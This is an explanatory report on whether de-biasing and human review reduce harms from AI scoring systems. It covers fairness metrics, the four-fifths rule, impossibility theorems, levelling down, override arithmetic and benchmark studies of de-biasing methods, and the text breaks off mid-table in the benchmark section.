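# Do de-biasing and human review reduce AI harms? Expected and measured effects

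## De-biasing, human review and how their effects are measured

Employers, lenders, hospitals, police forces and welfare agencies use AI models to score and sort people. The models make mistakes, some of which fall more heavily on one group than another. Organisations rely on two main remedies, de-biasing and human review. De-biasing is any change to a model's data, training, outputs, prompt or internal activity that is meant to reduce unequal treatment of groups. In human review, a person sees the model's output before it takes effect and can either accept it or override it by deciding differently.

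Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm, and 40 people in each group could do the job. The firm's screening model recommends 50 of the men and 30 of the women for interview. A recruiter sees each recommendation beside the CV and decides whom to interview.

The model wrongly passes over 8 of the 40 qualified men and 16 of the 40 qualified women. If it had missed women at the same rate as men, it would have missed only 8. The extra 8 are the discriminatory part of the error, associated with group membership rather than ability. Distinguishing overall error from its discriminatory part is useful because a fix for one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. For example, an engineer could close the gap by making the model pass over 16 qualified men as well, but the firm would then have eight more wrong outputs than before.

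Whether a biased output leads to harm also depends on what people do with it. If the model passes over a qualified woman, she loses nothing if the recruiter reads her CV and calls her anyway. The recruiter can also strike off a woman the model recommended, costing her the interview. In some uses, the harm comes before a person can correct the output. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of a system that picks out people for arrest and search. It points out that police may release a suspect after a human assessment, but that the system has already done some damage by then.

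### Where the two fixes act

Engineers can de-bias a model at five points. They can change the data, for example by adding records of women who did the job well. They can change the training by penalising the model for gaps between groups. They can adjust the model's output, for example by using a different cut-off score for each group. With a language model, they can instruct it in the prompt to disregard gender. They can also find the pattern of numbers inside the network that tracks gender and suppress it while the model runs.

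Forms of human review differ in what happens if the person does nothing. A person who must approve each decision is usually called a "human in the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares this person to a gate, since nobody gets an interview if the recruiter never clicks. A person who monitors a running system and can step in is usually called a "human on the loop". The paper compares this person to a switch, since the invitations go out as the model chose them if the recruiter does nothing. Someone who looks at aggregate results, such as the firm's quarterly interview figures, can change only later decisions, because the earlier ones have already taken effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a person as "over the loop", which is human review only in a loose sense at best.

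*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* identifies a typical weakness in each form of human review. Having a person approve every decision gives the strongest control, but reviewers start to rubber-stamp when cases come fast. Monitoring depends on people staying alert, and their attention fades. Reviewing decisions in aggregate can handle large volumes but catches harm to individuals late.

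Still, a person who reviews aggregates is better placed to notice discrimination. A recruiter who reads one CV at a time sees that a woman was rejected, but can't see that the model chose 50 men and 30 women. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time overseers, who correct single outputs, from "systemic" overseers, who watch data from days or weeks and can check whether groups fare equally across many decisions.

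A reviewer in the right position must also meet four conditions, which the EDPS adopts from earlier research: they need a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, real authority to override it, and intentions that fit the role. Reviewers who nominally meet all four can still go wrong in two well-known ways.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when contrary evidence is available. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions and were much less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. If the firm's recruiter behaves this way, 50 men and 30 women get interviews, the same numbers as without a recruiter.

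Selective adherence means following a model's advice more often when it agrees with one's own preferences or stereotypes. A recruiter who prefers men might accept all 50 men the model recommends but reject 10 of the 30 women. Only 20 women then get interviews, and the reviewed process is worse than the model alone. The recruiter has also made ten overrides, so anyone who took overrides as a sign of careful review would rate this recruiter above a colleague who made none.

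### The measures, worked through on one table

The firm's results break down as follows. In practice nobody would know all of these numbers, a point that comes up again below.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, recommended | 32 | 24 |
| Qualified, not recommended | 8 | 16 |
| Not qualified, recommended | 18 | 6 |
| Not qualified, not recommended | 42 | 54 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

A model "flags" a person when it predicts that the person has a particular property. Here the property is being qualified, and the flag is a recommendation. A false positive is a person whom the model flags but who lacks the property. The table has 18 false positives among men and 6 among women.

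| Measure | Formula | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | people with the property ÷ everyone in the group | 40/100 = 40% | 40/100 = 40% |
| Selection rate | people who receive the decision ÷ everyone in the group | 50/100 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Impact ratio | group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 50/50 = 1.00 | 30/50 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ everyone without the property | 18/60 = 30% | 6/60 = 10% |
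| False discovery rate | false positives ÷ everyone flagged | 18/50 = 36% | 6/30 = 20% |
| False positive share | false positives ÷ everyone in the group | 18/100 = 18% | 6/100 = 6% |

The last three rows count the same people but divide by different totals. Someone who wanted the model to look accurate could truthfully report that it wrongly flags 18% of men, and a critic could just as truthfully reply that 36% of the men it flags are flagged wrongly. The false positive share equals the false positive rate times the share of people without the property (30% × 60% = 18%), and it also equals the false discovery rate times the selection rate (36% × 50% = 18%). So if two groups have different base rates, an equal false positive rate will not give them an equal false positive share.

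Whether a false positive harms the person flagged depends on what the flag leads to. In the hiring example, the 18 unqualified men benefited from being recommended, and the 16 qualified women who were not recommended have grounds for complaint. If the table instead described a fraud check on benefit claimants, "qualified" would mean actual fraud and "recommended" would mean an investigation. Then 18 innocent men and 6 innocent women would be investigated, and men would be the group with grounds for complaint.

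Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these differences. The model is wrong about 26 men (8 + 18) and 22 women (16 + 6), so it is slightly more accurate for women, even though it rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men.

The conventional threshold for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the codified text, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The firm's model has an impact ratio of 0.60, well below the threshold of 0.80.

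Under the rule's exceptions, a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small and chance could explain it. If the firm had only ten applicants of each sex and the model recommended four men and three women, the ratio would be 0.75, and recommending one more woman would raise it to 1.00. With 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as 50 recommendations against 30 less than one time in a hundred.

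A less familiar part of the text, which the EEOC calls the "bottom line", matters more for human review. Agencies look first at the whole selection process and usually don't examine its components if the whole has no adverse impact. A recruiter who calls back enough of the women the model missed could therefore raise the ratio for the whole process above 0.8 while the model's ratio stays at 0.60. An auditor of the model and an auditor of the interviews would then reach opposite conclusions about the same firm.

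The legal standing of the rule is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which holds that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow for liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent, and so push employers towards race-based decisions. On that reasoning, an employer that adjusts a model to reach 0.8 for a racial group may itself be discriminating.

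The guidelines were still in effect at that point. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC has since sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. Researchers will probably keep using 0.8 as a rule of thumb even if the guidelines are rescinded, including in countries where it never had legal force.

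### Expected effect and measured effect

The expected effect of a fix is the benefit predicted before anyone uses it, based on theory, an offline test or a vendor's figures. The measured effect is the benefit found in real decisions or outcomes, against a stated comparison.

Suppose the firm's vendor de-biases the model and shows, on stored applications, that the impact ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.90, an expected gain of 0.30. When the firm installs the new version and counts interviews, the ratio is 0.80. It had been 0.70 with the unfixed model and the same recruiters, who were already calling some of the women the model missed, and 0.85 before the firm had any model. The fix therefore raised the ratio by 0.10 compared with the unfixed model, but left it 0.05 lower than under the old process. The first comparison is useful for deciding whether to de-bias a model already in use, and the second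 for deciding whether to have a model at all. Readers need to know which one was used to interpret a claim that "the fix improved fairness".

Besides a comparison, measuring an effect requires data on real decisions or outcomes, because recruiters may undo or repeat what the model does. The results must also be broken down by group. Selection rates require only a list of decisions and each person's group, but false positive rates also require knowing whether each person could do the job, which an employer rarely learns about people it turned away.

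A Danish study gives an idea of how much can be measured with a good dataset. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 recruiting assignments over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a model suggested 100 candidates. Recruiters could go through the list and then search for more people, or skip it and search the CV database on their own. The researchers divided the selection rate for women with a CV online by the rate for men, which amounts to an impact ratio with men as the reference group.

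| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's to men's rate |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the model's list | 0.813 |
| The model's top suggestions, with no recruiter | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.854 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is fairer than either part, but the gap between 0.813 and 0.854 is weak evidence for that because vacancies were not assigned at random. Recruiters decided when to open the list, often according to the industry and the difficulty of the job, and the ratio varies by occupation, from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care.

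The model's own suggestions give a rough idea of how much the mix of jobs might matter. Their ratio was 0.710 on vacancies where recruiters opened the list and 0.699 over all vacancies, which by a rough weighting puts the skipped vacancies near 0.68. The opened and skipped vacancies therefore apparently differed by about 0.03 before recruiters did anything, while the gap to be explained is only 0.041.

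A comparison within the vacancies where recruiters opened the list is more convincing. The model's top suggestions for these vacancies had a ratio of 0.710, and the people recruiters picked from the list had a ratio of 0.791. The jobs and the model are the same in both cases, so human review is the most likely cause of most of the improvement. This is somewhat surprising, because Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in its search results.

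These results still call for some caution. They measure whether candidates were contacted, not whether they were offered a job. The ratio covers everyone with a CV online, whether or not they suited the vacancy, so 1.0 is not necessarily the fair value. Jobindex also stopped asking for gender in 2021, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from first names for many candidates. The trends held when they used only self-reported gender.

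### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof holds for every system that meets its assumptions, and no experiment can establish a result that broadly. A proof can show that a certain combination of measures is impossible to achieve, so nobody needs to search for it. But it cannot show how large a gap is at a particular bank, or whether the bank meets the assumptions.

In a benchmark test, researchers run a model with and without a fix on the same stored cases. Nothing else changes, so the test isolates the effect of the fix well, and anyone with the data can repeat it. But no recruiter reads the output, no one gains or loses a job, and the "right answers" in the data may themselves record past discrimination. Results may also fail to hold because of distribution shift, a difference between the data on which people built or tested a model and the cases it is used on. For example,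 a firm that trained its model on applications from engineers and now screens nurses has no reason to expect its test results to hold. For these reasons, a benchmark result is an expected effect, however carefully the researchers obtained it.

Laboratory experiments test how human reviewers respond to advice. Researchers randomly assign participants to see good advice, biased advice or none, and they know which decisions are wrong because they planted the errors. This is the best way to find out whether advice causes a change in judgment. But the experiments are less realistic than office work, since participants usually make decisions about invented people for an hour or so, with little at stake and without a working recruiter's caseload or manager. The results are therefore solid evidence of how people respond to advice, but only a prediction of what would happen in any given office.

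Field studies follow professionals making real decisions, so they can measure a tool's effects in actual use. Their quality depends mostly on how people came to use the tool. If an agency introduces it at random or by an arbitrary cut-off date, researchers can attribute a change to it with some confidence. If staff choose when to consult it, as at Jobindex, the cases with and without the tool also differ in other ways, which may explain a difference in results. Findings from one employer may also not apply to another.

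An auditor of a system in use calculates selection rates or error rates by group from live decisions. This can reveal that a de-biased system still treats groups unequally, which is often what the public most wants to know. But an audit at a single date usually lacks a baseline, so the auditor may be unable to tell whether a ratio of 0.75 between two groups' rates is better or worse than last year's. Audits also cover only the data the organisation hands over, which may include the model's scores but not the decisions that followed.

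Operating records are the logs, override counts, complaints and appeal results that an organisation produces in its ordinary work. They cover far more cases than any experiment, over years, and people's behaviour wasn't affected by knowing that a researcher was watching. But they are easy to misread. If reviewers override only 1% of outputs, the model may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking carefully. Appeal results are also hard to interpret, because the people who appeal are those who knew they could and had the time. A high rate of successful appeals shows that many of the contested decisions were wrong, but not how many of the uncontested ones were.

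## What the mathematics predicts

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for US courts, was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of Black and white defendants labelled high risk did reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both were right, and the arithmetic that connects their claims limits what any de-biasing method can achieve.

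### How base rates drive error rates

The derivation also uses two other measures. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the property, which equals one minus the false discovery rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the property whom the model flags.

Take a group with base rate p. The model catches a share TPR of the people with the property, so true positives make up p × TPR of the group. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, because PPV is the share of flags that are right. Multiplying these gives the false positive share, and dividing by 1 − p, the share of people without the property, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

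FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a court tool scores 700 defendants from each of two groups. Half of group A and 30% of group B would reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the defendants who would reoffend (a TPR of 0.6), and 70% of the defendants it flags would reoffend (a PPV of 0.7).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 350 | 210 |
| Would reoffend, flagged | 210 | 126 |
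| Would not reoffend | 350 | 490 |
| Would not reoffend, flagged | 90 | 54 |
| PPV | 210/300 = 70% | 126/180 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 90/350 = 26% | 54/490 = 11% |

Among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are 2.3 times as likely as those in group B to get the high-risk label, even though the tool flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups (equal TPR) and its flags are equally reliable (equal PPV). Under these two conditions, the ratio depends only on the base rates. In the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Those base rates alone would produce a ratio of about 1.6. The rest of the gap arose mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

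Lazar Reich (2021) shows in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* that uncertain predictions often give the group with the lower average outcome both a lower TPR and a lower FPR, even when the model ignores group membership. Moving the cut-off score doesn't help much either. In a simulation of 20,000 people in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, again with base rates of 50% and 30%, the gap in error rates persists at every cut-off.

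### What the impossibility results prove

Chouldechova's result follows from the identity. If two groups have different base rates and the tool has the same PPV in both, then its false positive rates and its false negative rates (one minus TPR) cannot both be equal across the groups. The exception is when every flag is correct, because PPV is then 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups whatever their base rates. The earlier version of the paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), excludes this case by requiring PPV to be strictly between 0 and 1.

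An engineer therefore has to let at least one of the three measures differ. To equalise false positive rates at 11% while keeping PPV at 0.7, the tool in the example would have to catch only 26% of the reoffenders in group A instead of 60%. Raising group B's false positive rate to 26% is impossible, because the tool would have to catch 140% of that group's reoffenders. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculates that giving Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants, at the same PPV, would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. She suggests it may sometimes be better to let PPV differ. If the example tool had a TPR of 60% and a false positive rate of 18% in both groups, its flags would be right 77% of the time in group A and 59% in group B.

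Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that express a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30% have the property.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the property have the same average score in both groups.
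- Balance for the positive class: people with the property have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. For example, suppose the base rate is 50% in one group and 30% in the other. Let x be the average score of people without the property and y the average score of people with it. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

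The theorem also covers yes/no decisions, where its exception is narrower than Chouldechova's because calibration applies to the unflagged people too. Suppose the court tool never flagged anyone wrongly but missed 40% of reoffenders in each group. Her result would not rule this out. But 29% of the unflagged people in group A would reoffend, against 15% in group B, so "low risk" would mean something different in each group.

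Equal base rates make it possible for a model to meet all three conditions, but don't guarantee that it will. The hiring model in the previous section missed qualified women twice as often as qualified men, even though the base rate was 40% for both groups, so its vendor could not attribute the disparity to the theorem.

The theorem still applies when a human reviews the tool's output. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies equally to scores that people assign. If a judge adjusts the tool's labels, the judge's final labels also have a PPV and error rates, and the same identity connects them.

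*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) extends these results. When base rates differ between two groups, a useful but imperfect score cannot meet any two of these three conditions across the groups: scores have the same distribution overall, scores have the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and a given score has the same meaning. The paper also proves that no finite checklist of measures can certify a model as fair, because if the groups' data differ at all, some further measure will show a difference. This is a very demanding standard, since that difference may have no bearing on the decision.

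### What the results leave open

None of these proofs shows that improving one measure must worsen another. Suppose better data raised the court tool's PPV from 0.7 to 0.9 and its TPR from 0.6 to 0.8 in both groups. The false positive rate would fall from 26% to 9% in one group and from 11% to 4% in the other, shrinking the gap from 15 percentage points to 5. Every measure would be better for both groups, but the ratio between the two false positive rates would still be 2.3, so comparing only the ratios would miss the improvement.

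The proofs apply to exact or nearly exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues prove an approximate version, in which the data must come closer to one of the two exceptions as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero. But organisations often tolerate gaps of several points. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) find that when small gaps are allowed, many models can roughly equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV, even if base rates differ moderately, and they confirm this on five real datasets. In the court example, a tool that caught 50% of group A's reoffenders with a false positive rate of 17%, and treated group B as before, would have a PPV of 75% in group A and 70% in group B. The gap in false positive rates would fall from 15 points to 6, but TPR would differ by 10 points. Whether an engineer could build that tool depends on the data.

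*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) likewise describes a way to adjust a model's outputs that improved three conflicting measures at once with little loss of performance. By contrast, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) reports that the trade-off between fairness constraints and public safety can be large in the Florida data.

The theorems also take base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops this assumption and lets people change their conduct in response to the decision rule. Equal PPV and equal error rates can then hold together. By the identity, this means the rule has made the groups' base rates equal, unless every flag is right. The recorded base rates may also be wrong. Chouldechova notes that US police clear only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes,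 so many people recorded as not reoffending may have reoffended. If police catch offenders in one group more often, part of the difference in recorded base rates comes from policing rather than conduct.

An organisation still has to decide which measure matters most, as Amsterdam did for a welfare-fraud model covered in the section on audits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests matching the measure to the consequence. Equal false negative rates may matter most in a screening test that leads to a second look, while equal false positive rates matter more for detention, where a false positive can mean locking up someone who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one cut-off to everybody's score needs the scores to be calibrated.

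### Equality by making one group worse off

A measure of the gap between two groups improves by the same amount whether the worse-off group gains or the better-off group loses. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for cases where a method makes the better-off group worse off without helping the other group.

Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 patients in each group will develop cancer, and the system catches 60 of the cases among Black patients and 80 among white patients. Engineers relabel some borderline Black patients as high risk, and the system now catches 70 of their cases. The engineers then relabel borderline white patients as low risk until it catches only 70 of the cases in that group.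 This closes the gap, but the system misses 60 cancers, as many as at the start. Stopping after the first step would have left a gap of 10 percentage points and 50 missed cancers.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Engineers usually look for the most accurate model that meets an equality target, and changing a label reduces accuracy least where the model is least sure. Both groups contain such cases, so raising one group's rate a little and lowering the other's a little achieves equality with the smallest loss of accuracy. Bringing Black patients up to 80 would mean changing labels the model is more confident about, which would reduce accuracy more. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that developers commonly report only the gap between groups, so a reader can't see that one group's rate has fallen.

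A fairness rule levels down when it makes the better-off group worse off without helping the worse-off group. Giving women ten more of a firm's 80 interview slots leaves ten fewer for men, but it isn't levelling down because women gain. In advertising, the total number of ads shown can shrink. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a platform that must show important ads equally to men and women. When competition between advertisers has a strong enough effect, the platform does best by showing men fewer of these ads and women no more than before. Requiring the platform to keep the total number of ads constant prevents this. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) notes that the compliance metrics in a settlement with Meta did not include this requirement.

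Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. If the system must catch at least 75% of cancers in each group, engineers have to improve it for Black patients but gain nothing by making it worse for white patients. In three classification tasks, *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) finds that simply penalising unfairness during training can produce a model that serves at least one group worse than another model would, and no group better.

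### Welfare after the decision

Even a fix that gives the disadvantaged group more approvals may not help its members in the long run. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) model a bank that lends to people above a cut-off credit score. Borrowers gain points if they repay and lose points if they default. The researchers study how one round of lending changes a group's average score.

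"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" simulates lending in which repayment raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises the borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. People whose chance lies between 67% and 80% would benefit on average from loans the bank doesn't want to make, so a fairness rule that pushes the bank to lend to them raises their group's average score. If the rule pushes the bank to lend to people far below 67%, the losses from defaults can outweigh those gains and the group's average score falls.

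Liu and colleagues ran the model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, a rule that required equal lending rates for Black and white applicants led the bank to lend so much that the average Black score fell. A rule that required equal lending rates among people who would repay did not. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, neither rule lowered the average, because the bank had started out stricter and so had more room to lend safely.

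The simulation's result depends on assumed gains and losses, and the model assumes that refusal does not harm the applicant, so it is not evidence that equal lending rates harm Black borrowers in practice. Either rule can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The rule based on people who would repay can even lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule. But if the bank underestimates that group's ability to repay, fairness rules help in a wider range of cases. The researchers argue that a bank with a good model of outcomes could skip the parity rule and maximise the group's score directly, within a limit on lost profit.

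*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives conditions under which a fairer policy also benefits the lender, once the policy's decisions have changed the population. For rules that help the worst-off group without lowering any group's acceptance rate, it is sufficient that accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point leaves that person less costly to the lender than a rejection would. For rules that equalise the groups, which may lower the advantaged group's acceptance rate, the lender's gain on one group must also outweigh its loss on the other.

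Their paper also warns against judging a policy by its later accuracy. When the lender's loss counts wrong predictions, it can fall as applicants become less creditworthy, because a population with many obvious defaulters is easy to classify.

### Human review as arithmetic

The effect of human review on yes/no decisions can be worked out in a similar way. Suppose the model is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer overrides a share d of the wrong outputs and a share f of the right ones. With only two possible decisions, overriding a wrong output makes it right and overriding a right one makes it wrong. The error rate after review is therefore:

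final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

This is an accounting identity, not a finding. It follows from the definitions, and it predicts nothing until somebody measures the three rates.

Review reduces error only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil. This happens when d/f exceeds (1 − e)/e, where d is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer overrides, f is the share of right outputs they override, and e is the model's error rate. For example, a reviewer might override 40% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. If the model is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 80 and spoils 40, so the error rate falls from 20% to 16%. If the model is wrong in only 100 cases, the same reviewer corrects 40 and spoils 45, so the error rate rises from 10% to 10.5%.

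| Model's error rate | d/f must exceed | Error after review (d = 0.4, f = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 16% |
| 10% | 9 | 10.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 7.75% |
| 1% | 99 | 5.55% |

The more accurate the model, the more selective its reviewer has to be. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors will still add more errors than they remove if they override more than about one correct output in 250. In practice, d and f would probably also change with the model's accuracy. People may override a more accurate model less often, which lowers f, but its remaining errors may be harder to spot, which lowers d.

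An organisation can also change e in the formula by choosing which cases a person reviews, since e is the error rate among those cases. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 30 of them fall among 100 cases it marks as doubtful. If the same reviewer sees only those 100, they correct 12 errors and add about 3.5, for a final error rate of about 4.2%. Reviewing all 1,000 would give 7.75%. This assumes that the reviewer does as well on doubtful cases as on the rest.

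In an experiment reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants overrode 35.1% of the AI's wrong recommendations and 18.4% of its right ones, a ratio of 1.9. Their accuracy of about 66% implies that the AI was right about two-thirds of the time, so the ratio had to exceed 2 for review to improve accuracy. Review therefore left accuracy roughly unchanged.

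Raising d without also raising f is difficult. When the AI in that experiment showed predicted outcomes as its explanation, participants overrode fewer right recommendations but also fewer wrong ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a similar pattern in fact-checking, where the kinds of assistance that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Showing people the evidence without the AI's verdict was the exception.

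The formula does not extend to tasks with many possible answers, because a reviewer can reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who rejected an incorrect suggestion answered correctly only 28.9% of the time.

Applying the formula to each group separately shows how review can create or remove a disparity. Suppose a model is wrong for 20% of both men and women. With d = 0.4 and f = 0.05 for men, their error rate falls to 16%. If the reviewer is less careful with women's cases, with d = 0.2 and f = 0.1, women's error rate rises to 24%, creating an 8-point gap. Now suppose the model is wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women. If the reviewer again has d = 0.4 and f = 0.05 for men, but d = 0.6 and f = 0.03 for women, the error rates become 10.5% and 10.4%, almost closing the gap.

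A reviewer who treats both groups identically multiplies the gap between their error rates by 1 − d − f. With d = 0.4 and f = 0.05, error rates of 10% for men and 20% for the other group become 10.5% and 16%, so the gap narrows from 10 points to 5.5, but men's error rate rises slightly. In the extreme case, a reviewer who ignored the cases and tossed a coin would give both groups an error rate of 50%, which is another example of levelling down because the decisions would be equally useless for both. Total error also combines wrongful recommendations with wrongful rejections, so a check for discrimination in hiring would need separate override rates for recommended and rejected candidates.

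### Information and aims outside the formula

Defenders of human review can accept this arithmetic and still reply that reviewers often know things the model doesn't. A caseworker may have spoken to the family, or a recruiter may know that a gap in a CV was parental leave. This knowledge lets them override wrong outputs without overriding many right ones, so d/f could be high even with a very accurate model. The section on field studies examines whether it is high in practice. One paper discussed there, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), found that child-welfare screeners were less likely to follow a tool when its displayed score was wrong.

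Reviewers may also pursue aims that nobody gave the model. The formula counts an output as right if it correctly predicts an outcome such as repayment or rearrest. If a judge releases a high-risk defendant because detention would leave a child without a carer, and the defendant is rearrested, the release adds to f even if it was the better decision. A release by a judge who favours some defendants would add to f in the same way. To tell the two apart, an organisation has to decide which aims reviewers may pursue and ask them to record their reasons.

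## Benchmark tests of de-biasing in predictive models

The impossibility results show which measures conflict, but not how much a de-biasing method narrows a gap in practice or what it makes worse. Benchmark tests estimate both. There are many methods to test, and *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveyed 341 publications on them.

### How three common methods work

Suppose a firm trains a hiring model on past records of 100 men and 100 women, and its managers hired 50 of the men and 30 of the women. Deleting the sex column does little good, because other columns carry much of the same information. Reweighting keeps every record but makes some count for more than others during training. Each combination of group and label gets this weight:

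weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

Each record's weight is the share of records its combination of group and label would have if the two were unrelated, divided by the share it actually has. Men make up 50% of the records and hired people 40%, so hired men would make up 20% if sex and hiring were unrelated. They actually make up 25%, so each of their records gets a weight of 0.20/0.25 = 0.8.

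| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hired | 50 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Men, not hired | 50 | 1.20 | 60 |
| Women, hired | 30 | 1.33 | 40 |
| Women, not hired | 70 | 0.86 | 60 |

In the weighted data, 40% of each group were hired. A model trained on this data is less likely to recommend men more often, but it still can, because reweighting doesn't force its outputs to be equal. Amsterdam used reweighting on its welfare-fraud model.

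Ordinary training minimizes prediction error. Constrained training adds a penalty for differences between groups, so it minimizes error + λ × gap, where the engineer chooses λ. Suppose model A is wrong 20% of the time with a gap of 20 percentage points, and model B is wrong 22% of the time with a gap of 5 points. With λ = 0.1, A scores 0.220 and B scores 0.225, so training selects A. With λ = 0.5, A scores 0.300 and B scores 0.245, so training selects B.

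Adversarial training has a similar effect but uses a second model, the adversary, which is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions. The first model is trained both to predict the label well and to make the adversary less accurate. If the adversary does no better than chance, the first model's predictions no longer reveal the group.

Group-specific thresholds change the cut-off score for each group without changing the model. If one cut-off passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the engineer can lower the cut-off for women until 50% of them pass. The engineer can instead choose cut-offs that equalise true positive rates. A variant called reject option classification changes only the least certain decisions, giving the disadvantaged group the favourable outcome and the other group the unfavourable one.

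Using different cut-offs for different groups is legally difficult because whoever applies them must know each applicant's group and may treat two people with the same score differently because of it. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Reweighting needs group membership only in the training data, so the finished model can work without it. This makes reweighting easier to defend legally, although the Justice Department's 2026 reasoning against race-based adjustments might apply to it too.

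### Gains and losses on tabular data

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, August 2025) is the most informative comparison of de-biasing methods on tabular data (records in rows and columns). It tested eight methods, including reweighting, adversarial training and adjusting outputs to equalise error rates, on five datasets covering income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare use. Dividing the datasets by sex, race, age or two of these at once gave 11 prediction problems. The researchers trained four types of model on each problem, giving 44 tasks, and ran every method 20 times per task on random splits of the data.

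Unlike most earlier studies, this one also reported results for each group. Testing eight methods on the 32 tasks with a single sensitive attribute gave 256 comparisons with the original model. The table shows the number of statistically significant changes. A positive prediction here is the favourable one, such as good credit.

| Measure | Favoured group: rose | Favoured group: fell | Other group: rose | Other group: fell |
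|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 19 | 133 | 164 | 8 |
| True positive rate | 19 | 130 | 142 | 11 |
| False positive rate | 17 | 117 | 156 | 7 |

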